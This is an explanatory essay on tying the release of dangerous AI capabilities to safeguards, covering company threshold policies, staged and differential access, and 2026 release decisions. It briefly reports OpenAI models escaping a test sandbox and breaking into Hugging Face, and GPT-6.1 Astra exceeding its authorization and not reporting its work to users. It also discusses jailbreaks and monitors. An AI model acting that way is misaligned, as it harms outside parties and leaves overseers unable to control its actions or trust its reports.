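# Conditioning the release of dangerous AI capabilities on accompanying safeguards

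## What it means to tie release to safeguards

Conditional release means making a dangerous AI capability available to outsiders only with safeguards that limit its misuse. Several of these capabilities are useful to both attackers and defenders. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or an intruder break in. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, training data on pathogens lets a model help with vaccine work but could also let it help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. A developer with such a model can keep it in-house, release it as it is, or release it with safeguards. People disagree about which option is right and whether the developer should be the one to choose.

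### Terms

A *capability* is something a model can do for its user. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to company safety policies, defines dangerous capabilities as abilities to cause significant harm through intentional misuse or accident. Its examples include writing code that exploits software vulnerabilities and helping troubleshoot a biological weapon. Many such abilities are *dual-use*, meaning they have both protective and harmful uses. *Uplift* is the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives someone beyond what they could get elsewhere. A chatbot that recites a page of a public textbook gives almost no uplift, even if the page contains alarming material.

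*Release* means making a capability usable by people outside the developer, which can happen in two quite different ways. The developer can offer a *hosted model*, which runs on the provider's computers and is available to customers through a website or an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets other software send the model requests. Or the developer can publish an *open-weight model* by making its weights public, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves.

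A *safeguard* limits the harm a released capability can do. Developers can build some safeguards into the model by filtering hazardous material out of its training data or training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as identity checks, monitoring of use, and *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they score as harmful. Defensive tools for likely victims are also safeguards.

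Safeguards can fail in two ways. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block, and a *universal jailbreak* works across a class of harmful requests. A *wrongful block* occurs when a safeguard stops a harmless request, such as a pharmacist's question about a toxic dose.

### Four kinds of condition

A developer can attach conditions to a release in four main ways.

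- A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which stated safeguards become compulsory. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the AI company promised not to deploy models above a certain level until thorough adversarial testing found no risk of catastrophe.
- *Staged release* goes to successively wider groups, or in successively stronger versions, with a decision between stages. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019.
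- *Bundled release* puts the capability out only in a package that contains its safeguards. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives the example of a text generator paired with a classifier that filters its output.
- *Access by type of user* gives different people different capabilities. Google's cloud image service could recognise the faces of certain celebrities, and Google limited who could use that feature; the trusted access programmes that AI companies run for vetted users work on the same principle.

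In practice developers combine these. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common sequence among its members, in which developers test the model, see whether it crosses a threshold, apply safeguards if it does, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Something like this happened in 2025. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that multiple companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Those companies acted because they could not show that the models were safe, which is a much lower bar for action than proof of danger.

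### Hosted models and downloads

The choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights matters more than any single safeguard, because it determines whether the developer can later change its mind. Shevlane explains the difference by pointing out that a model is both a tool and information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy. A provider that hosts the model lets people use the tool but keeps the file. It can therefore monitor use, limit the number of requests, block customers who break the rules, change the rules, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. A developer that publishes the file gives up these controls, and recipients can share the file or retrain the model until it stops refusing requests.

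A developer also cannot solve the problem by publishing most of the file and holding back the dangerous part. Microsoft researchers feared that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had a complete working system. Shevlane concludes that no level of "how to" knowledge is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

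The UK government concluded that developers should deploy models in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones. That order still requires good security. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion, intending to publish the weights later, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Even without a leak, a customer can try to train a copy of a hosted model on its answers, and withdrawing access doesn't undo what a user has already learned.

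### Where the idea came from

#### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2, in the first well-known attempt to stagger a language model's release over fears of misuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into non sequiturs. That was new at the time, but weak by later standards.

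OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, as described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The 124-million-parameter model came out in February, the 355-million one in May, the 774-million one in August and the full 1.5-billion one in November. The gaps were meant to give OpenAI time to study each size before releasing the next, and everyone else time to adapt. Meanwhile, four research organisations studied GPT-2 under agreements with the company. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.07 for the 355-million one, and OpenAI treated the small increase between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could produce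 extremist propaganda after further training on such material. By August, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding it was becoming less useful.

With the last stage, OpenAI published a detector, an early case of a safeguard released with a model. The detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI said this was not accurate enough for the detector to work alone, and acknowledged that publishing it would help adversaries evade detection.

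In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues reported minimal evidence that GPT-2 had been misused and treated staged release as a method worth developing, though some critics at the time suspected a publicity stunt. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI classed GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" from a time when it expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump. It said it now preferred iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and learning from their use. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and had since left OpenAI, disputed this account. According to Nolan, he said that no part of the decision rested on a belief in sudden jumps, and that releasing a model in steps and sharing lessons at each one already *was* iterative deployment.

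The record cannot show whether there was little visible misuse because the fears were overblown, because the delay worked, or because GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be useful to spammers. OpenAI's monitoring relied heavily on public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues said it could miss state-backed groups. Staged release was also a crude safeguard. OpenAI released each model as a download, so it could delay access but not withdraw it, and Shevlane notes that the smaller models were worse at nearly everything, including harmless tasks.

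#### Structured access

OpenAI handled its next model, GPT-3, differently. From June 2020 it kept the model on its own servers and let approved users reach it through an API. It sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, those it banned, such as spam, and those it would judge case by case, such as writing social media posts. In 2022, Shevlane named this kind of arrangement *structured access* and defined it as needing two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the system, and can be technical (a filter) or procedural (vetting the customer). Controls on modification and reproduction stop the user from altering or copying the system to get around the use controls. GPT-2's release had no controls of the second kind, so Shevlane does not count it as structured access.

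OpenAI's experience with the API gave the approach some support. After about two years, the company reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. If developers forecast misuse that poorly, being able to change the rules after release is very useful.

#### Threshold policies

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and GPT-3 through an API, but in neither case did it commit in advance to particular safeguards at particular levels of danger. Policies with such commitments began in 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had suggested them, and Anthropic says it was the first major AI company to publish one, in September of that year. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy borrowed its structure from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model reached the third AI safety level if access to it would substantially raise the risk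 of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It committed to pausing training or delaying deployment whenever its safety measures failed to keep up with its models' capabilities.

The UK government included the same elements in its guide a month later: thresholds set in advance, specific safeguards promised at each threshold, and preparations to pause if the safeguards were missing. The practice has since spread. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, though most efforts of this kind remain voluntary.

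### A simple comparison

A few lines of arithmetic show what is at stake in the choice. The units are invented and the numbers purely illustrative. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a capability, and *H* the harm from an unguarded release that would not happen anyway. Let *c* be the share of the benefit lost to wrongful blocks, *r* the share of the harm that survives the safeguards, and *K* the harm that the safeguard itself adds. The options then score as follows:

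- Withholding: 0
- Unguarded release: *B* − *H*
- Bundled release: (1 − *c*)*B* − *rH* − *K*

Suppose *B* = 100, *H* = 150, *c* = 0.05, *r* = 0.2 and *K* = 10. Bundled release scores 95 − 30 − 10 = 55, while unguarded release scores −50. The table shows the results when some inputs change and the rest stay the same.

| Case | Withhold | Unguarded | Bundled | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0 | −50 | 55 | Bundled |
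| Weak safeguards (*r* = 0.9) | 0 | −50 | −50 | Withhold |
| Milder capability (*H* = 30) | 0 | 70 | 79 | Bundled |
| Milder capability, hazardous safeguard (*H* = 30, *K* = 25) | 0 | 70 | 64 | Unguarded |

In the second row, the safeguards still prevent a tenth of the harm, or 15 units, but the lost benefit and added hazard also total 15, so the bundle is no better than unguarded release. With the other starting values fixed, bundling beats withholding only while *r* stays below about 0.57. In the milder case, bundling beats unguarded release only while *K* is under 19. A bundle can therefore be worse than withholding because its safeguards let too much harm through, or worse than unguarded release because the lost benefit and added hazard outweigh the harm prevented.

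*H* is probably the hardest term to estimate. For a rare catastrophe it is an expected value, a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss, so modest disagreements about the probability outweigh everything else. *H* also depends on what would happen without the release. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a developer can argue that its own release adds almost nothing. In 2023, Anthropic addressed this problem by measuring risk against a baseline that included search engines and textbooks but excluded other companies' language models, because otherwise each company could use another's model to excuse its own. The benefit should also be measured against what is already available, since a second copy of a widely available tool helps less than the first.

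The formula also treats release as a single decision with known inputs. A developer that hosts its model can start with a guess at *r*, watch what happens and tighten the safeguards. If the model can be downloaded, *r* may rise as people learn to remove the protections, and the developer cannot stop this.

The main positions on conditional release differ mostly over the size of these quantities and who should estimate them. A developer that sells access has a commercial interest in a high *B* and a low *H*. Shevlane acknowledges this conflict in his own scheme and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the standards instead. Someone must also decide what to assume when nobody has a good estimate. According to Nolan, Brundage complained that OpenAI's account of GPT-2 seemed to demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone could justify holding a model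 back. In the terms used here, that amounts to setting *H* at zero until someone proves otherwise.

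## The case for releasing only when safeguards meet a set standard

People who favour this approach want a developer to decide how to handle a missing estimate before the model exists. The developer would set capability thresholds, and the safeguards each one requires, long before it has a finished model to sell. If the model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, the developer would delay the release until they were.

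### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls such rules *if-then commitments*. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he writes that they take the form "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in ..." If the mitigations are not ready in time, the developer delays deployment, and if necessary development, until they are.

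One example he gives of a dangerous capability, which he calls a *tripwire*, is advice good enough to give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer whose model has this ability may deploy it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store the weights only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. These restrictions don't apply to models without the ability.

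Someone then has to determine whether a model has reached the tripwire. In the ideal experiment, people without expertise would try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run it. Karnofsky lists more practical substitutes. Volunteers can attempt similar laboratory work on a harmless stand-in. A human expert can play the part of a future AI model in a chat window, which shows where advice helps most. Most often, testers ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering questions is easier than coaching someone through building a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably safe, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. For this reason, commitments can include a buffer, with safeguards required once tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

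### Why fix the standard in advance

Supporters argue that a model's danger depends partly on its developer. One supporter, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a model's potential for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on "what safeguards its developers put in place, and how they test them" (Amodei 2026). On this view, a stronger model can be as safe to release as a weaker one if its safeguards have improved enough to match. In the earlier arithmetic, the harm that gets past the safeguards is *rH*, so if *H* doubles from 150 to 300, *r* has to fall from 0.2 to 0.1 to hold that harm at 30.

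Proponents want the standard fixed early because the pressure to release grows as launch approaches. By then the developer has paid for training, has some idea what the model will earn and can see what its rivals are selling, but can still only guess at the harm. Anthropic concedes that work on safeguards can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities, and that it needs a way to force itself to prioritize that work. Agreement may also be easier early on. Karnofsky points out that people who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can accept the same rule, since the sceptics should expect it to cost little more than running the tests.

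A rule that can block a launch also gives the whole company a reason to care about safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes its own rule as an "internal forcing function" and credits it with leading the company to build classifiers meant to stop its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Amodei calls this kind of spread a "race to the top" and says hiring can contribute to it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

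All of this is Anthropic's account of its own policy, and public pressure or the prospect of regulation might have led the company to build the same classifiers. Still, Anthropic did build them, and it had an unusually good reason to, because it could not launch without them.

### What the companies' rules require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, isn't a neutral observer, because it was part of the Alignment Research Center when the centre suggested such policies.

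All twelve policies include safeguards on deployment, but only nine define capability thresholds, and only nine give conditions for halting deployment. Eight do both, which is roughly the minimum for an if-then rule about release. Seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that commitment, a dangerous model can pass because the testers didn't try hard enough to find out what it can do.

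#### OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is *High* if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. In biology, this means helping novices create known threats meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. A model is *Critical* if it opens up an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI uses automated benchmarks and expert assessments to decide which threshold a model meets.

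A model that reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company deploys it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of possible harm that the thresholds are based on, and the company itself judges whether the safeguards are good enough. METR lists OpenAI among the eight companies with conditions for halting development.

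In an earlier version of the framework, which Karnofsky quotes, OpenAI scored models with their safeguards in place and could deploy only those that scored "medium" or below. OpenAI now classifies a model's capability first and then assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, so a model classified as Critical can still be released if they are.

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines *Critical Capability Levels* by working out how a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities it would need to do so. The levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model reaches the first level for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough that the additional expected harm is severe.

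Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests meant to catch a model before it reaches a dangerous capability level, and responds with tighter security, limits on deployment, or both. Karnofsky notes that in the 2024 version of its framework, Google had not yet matched particular safeguards to particular levels and decided case by case. If the safeguards were late, it would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests, which is a looser promise than a plain halt. METR's comparison, which uses the later version 3.0, lists Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

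#### Anthropic

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon
- helping expert teams to make new kinds, with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19
- having enough access and autonomy inside important organisations to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
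- automating or greatly speeding up the work of top research teams, for which the working test is whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one

Anthropic no longer tries to specify the tests far in advance. Instead, a developer should make a strong argument that the risk is low, using the best evidence available at the time. Anthropic puts its own arguments in a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts write the report, and other staff look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

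For known weapons, Anthropic promises specific safeguards whatever its competitors do: classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, exemptions only for trusted users, and continual attempts to break its own defences. For the more advanced thresholds, it publishes one list of steps that it plans to take regardless and another of stronger steps that the whole industry should take. It says of the stronger steps that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

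### What Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's commitment was stronger before 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, contrasts version 3.0 with the original commitment to pause. Under the 2025 version, regardless of what other companies were doing, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after adding the required safeguards and checking that the model didn't need stronger ones.

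Under Version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models at or near the research-automation threshold. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. The promise doesn't cover the case where a careless rival is close behind, in which the old promise would have had the greatest downside.

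Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let careless ones set the pace, and lose its chance to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic also gives other reasons. Thresholds had turned out to be vaguer than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. No company could provide on its own some of the security that the higher levels seemed to need, and the research organisation RAND describes its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy,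 but that this would have defeated the purpose.

The change also reverses the 2023 rule that excluded other companies' models from the baseline. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic argue that its models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models. Both the board and the Trust must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on this argument, and Anthropic must still acknowledge the absolute risk.

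The objection is that companies feel the most pressure to cut corners when a rival is close, so a pledge that lapses when a rival catches up gives little protection. The surviving clause may also rarely apply. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei himself says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. And if every company waits for proof that the others are being careful, none of them has to be careful first.

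Anthropic's defenders can reply that a promise the company would have broken under pressure had little value, and that it withdrew the promise openly before the situation it covered arose. The main disagreement is whether one company's pause would change what the others do. Anthropic's positions on this are hard to reconcile, because it expects its good practices to spread by example but gave up the pause pledge because it expected other companies not to pause. Both could be true if practices that are easy to adopt spread and burdensome ones do not, but that would limit what a race to the top can achieve where safety is most burdensome.

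### Astra

OpenAI's rules had their hardest test so far in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Astra, a more capable model still in development, was not involved. But on 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. All its earlier models had been High at most. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

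- It can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, so the finding affected work inside the company as well as the launch. OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a system that acts by itself). It had already paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It kept certain larger training runs for future versions on hold longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

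On 1 September, OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm designation. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws, disclosed between June and August, in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a well-protected operating system to gain full control.

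In the same announcement, OpenAI cleared Astra for release. It said it had to guard against attackers using the model and against the model taking unauthorised actions by itself, and that its safeguards now sufficiently minimised the risk. Astra had refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests. The company limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, according to the news agency AFP, 27 days after the first warning.

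### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model also fell short in telling users what work it had done.

The shortfall was therefore in the model's own behaviour. A filter that catches malicious requests would not have fixed it, because a model can exceed its instructions even when an honest customer gives it an ordinary task. Jain described a trade-off between staying within limits and avoiding "laziness", the habit of giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. OpenAI already ran monitors on Astra that stopped actions they flagged as unauthorised, and it could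 have tried releasing the model with closer monitoring. But OpenAI had said on 1 September that such monitors could not replace a well-behaved model, so release depended on improving the model itself.

### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened monitoring. The release pause is a direct example of conditional release, because Anthropic held back models it already had when a safeguard was not good enough.

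The essay also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for its next generation of models from November to January. The delay, of at least six weeks, was meant to give the company time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it. The release pause was separate; it had no fixed length and was about classifiers that block misuse.

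Some news reports confused the release pause with the training delay. Johnson's article gives the length of the release pause as six weeks, which was the length of the training delay, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) presents the training delay as a pause in release. Scripps News distinguishes the two. It also notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced lines, so the release pause was either very recent or partial. On 3 December, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the training delay did not affect models already on sale. By then, no one had reported that the release pause had ended.

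Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to ABC News. This is only weak evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution. The company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, and Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the preceding weekend.

### Does the rule bind the company that wrote it?

These episodes show that AI companies do sometimes hold models back, but it is less clear how much their published rules influenced those decisions. OpenAI explicitly invoked its framework when it restricted work on Astra. Jain's explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra referred to a "bar" without naming a threshold, and in the passage on the release pause Amodei gives neither a threshold nor a score that the classifiers must reach. Those two decisions look more like judgement than the application of a rule. Anthropic's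 policy has stated since April 2026 that the company may pause whenever it sees fit, but the company could also end such a pause at its own discretion.

The Astra case shows how much room a rule can leave. "Sufficiently minimize" has no number attached. OpenAI chose the tests, ran or commissioned them, and announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were adequate in the same post, while a new round of attacks on those safeguards was still under way. An outsider could not have said beforehand which result would have stopped the launch. On the other hand, OpenAI did apply the Critical label. It could have argued that breaking one browser and one operating system fell short of "many" critical systems, and it read the definition against its own interest. (A frightening label can also be good publicity, as some critics suspected with GPT-2.)

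Developers' power to amend the rule is a bigger weakness. All twelve companies in METR's comparison provide for updates, which is reasonable, since nobody could have written good rules in 2023 for the models of 2026. But Anthropic's record suggests that the rule constrains a developer much less once compliance becomes difficult. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a set of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, when it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the matching security standard, which then no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional pause. Anthropic published all of these changes and gave a reason for each.

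Publishing these rules gives them some force. Because Anthropic had put its pause pledge in writing, people could see that the company had dropped it. OpenAI would have found it hard to ignore its own definition of Critical after its testers had broken into a protected browser. A company can still abandon a published rule, but it has to do so in public and explain why.

Outside checks are still limited, but they are growing. Under version 3.0, Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, but the reviewers check only whether the company followed its procedures. It must get a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model at the research-automation threshold and omits important information, and none of its models met that condition in February 2026. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. By November,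 according to Johnson, evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were working inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

The law also adds some pressure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, although they write the framework and choose the thresholds themselves. Anthropic meets that requirement with a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the legal duty does not automatically extend to the policy's promises. In his November essay, Amodei goes beyond voluntary rules and proposes legislation that would block models past certain thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

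## The case for giving different users different safeguards

Threshold policies mostly set conditions on the model, but when OpenAI released Astra it also restricted who could use the most advanced cyber abilities. Supporters of *differential access* argue that the same model can be safe for one person to use and dangerous for another, so a developer should lift some safeguards for people it has reason to trust and keep them for everyone else.

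### Why the user matters

A *proof-of-concept exploit* is a small program that shows that a software flaw lets someone break in. Software maintainers want these programs to help them decide which reported flaws to fix first, while intruders want to build them into attacks. Both groups may send a model the same request, so a classifier that sees only the request has to block both or let both through.

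The earlier arithmetic shows what a developer might gain by basing safeguards on who the user is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that releasing the ability to write exploits without safeguards would bring 100 units of benefit and 150 of harm, for a score of −50. A filter that blocks every exploit request scores 0, because it removes the benefit along with the harm. Suppose also that vetted defenders account for 60 of the 100 units of benefit, and that giving the ability only to them still allows a tenth of the harm, through bad vetting or theft. This option scores 60 − 15 = 45, and it beats the blanket filter as long as it allows less than 40% of the harm.

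The argument for giving different users different safeguards works best where a group small enough to vet can produce much of the benefit. That is plausible in cybersecurity, since a few companies write software that runs on most of the world's computers. It is less obviously true in biology, where useful research is spread across thousands of laboratories.

### Three levels of access

IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes differential access as a way to tilt cybersecurity towards defenders by shaping who can use advanced AI. It sets out three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous:

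- *Promote access* suits lower-risk capabilities, such as those that people can already get from open-weight models. The developer makes the model widely available and encourages defenders to adopt it, for example with discounts or technical help.
- *Manage access* suits medium-risk capabilities. A large operating-system company might get the model with almost no safeguards. A vetted independent researcher might get proof-of-concept exploits but no detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else would get the ordinary, guarded version.
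- *Deny by default* suits the highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would let a criminal gang attack like a well-funded state. Only a few defenders get in, after rigorous vetting and under continuous monitoring.

To choose between these, a developer first rates the model's cyber skills. One scale, from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The highest rating counts, so a developer would treat a model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another as a 5. The developer then sets a goal. A narrow goal is more useful because it shortens the list of possible users. "Fewer flaws in open-source software" leaves a very long list, while "fewer flaws in new code before anyone installs it" narrows it to the people who write the code and the platforms they write it on.

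Next, the developer compares possible users on two measures. *Criticality* is how much damage a successful attack on them would cause, and *maturity* is how well they can secure and use the model. Makers of operating systems and cloud services score high on both and get access first. Power and water companies are just as critical, but many have decades-old control systems and no AI staff, so a developer may help them more by giving the model to the security firms that protect them. Independent researchers often have the skill but are numerous and hard to oversee, so they get access later and would be among the first to lose it if the risk rose sharply.

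Some defenders benefit even under deny by default. Otherwise, defenders would be unprepared if an attacker stole the model or built a similar one. Even under the strictest arrangement, the model's owner, perhaps a government, can help people who have no access to it by using it to run test attacks on their systems and telling them the results.

### One model under two names

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, came close to denying access by default. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that provide critical software infrastructure. The launch partners included 12 major technology firms, among them Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, according to *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, an IAPS policy memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt. Participants were to find and fix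 flaws in widely used software. Anthropic said it hoped to offer the same level of ability to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched a single new model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, has safeguards on cybersecurity, on biology and chemistry, and on attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, has the cyber safeguards lifted. Both cost the same, so a customer cannot simply pay more to remove the safeguards. (The US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend both models that month, as AFP reports.)

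When Fable's classifiers flag a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. A wrongful block therefore harms the user less than a refusal would, which allowed Anthropic to make the classifiers cautious. Anthropic said that this fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but at launch Fable sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model. Someone drafting contracts might never notice the safeguards, while a biologist would seldom get the new model's help with biology.

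Anthropic previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It widened the block because its models had become better at real research. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and they did better than specialised protein models even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

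Anthropic planned a trusted access programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. It would start with a small number of researchers from a range of life-science organisations. A virologist in the programme would get help with viruses but not with hacking, and a security engineer at a Glasswing company would get the reverse. If Anthropic let in the wrong person, the safeguards in the other field would still apply to them.

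Glasswing's entry process was less formal than its safeguards. Anthropic added partners periodically, in consultation with the US government, and planned a wider programme with a more systematic application process for cybersecurity organisations.

Another safeguard applies to everyone. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's platform, and then deletes it in almost all cases. It uses these records to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to block fewer legitimate requests. It promises not to train models on the records and logs every time an employee looks at them. Retention matters most for Mythos 5, because that model lacks the cyber classifiers and Anthropic needs another way to notice misuse. But a security firm's requests may describe flaws that its clients have not yet fixed,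 so the firm has to trust Anthropic to protect that information.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is open to a broader group than Glasswing was. According to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, OpenAI vets security vendors, other organisations and independent researchers, then gives them specially tuned cyber models. This is closer to the "manage access" approach. Including individuals makes sense because a skilled person working alone can find an important flaw, though checking many individuals is harder than checking a dozen famous companies.

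OpenAI was stricter with Astra. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged the restriction would stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate defensive work. It planned to let more defenders use the restricted abilities later through Daybreak Blue. The general version kept its cyber safeguards, and OpenAI warned that these might interrupt harmless tasks, even some unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex might have to review a flagged action, while a task run through the API would stop.

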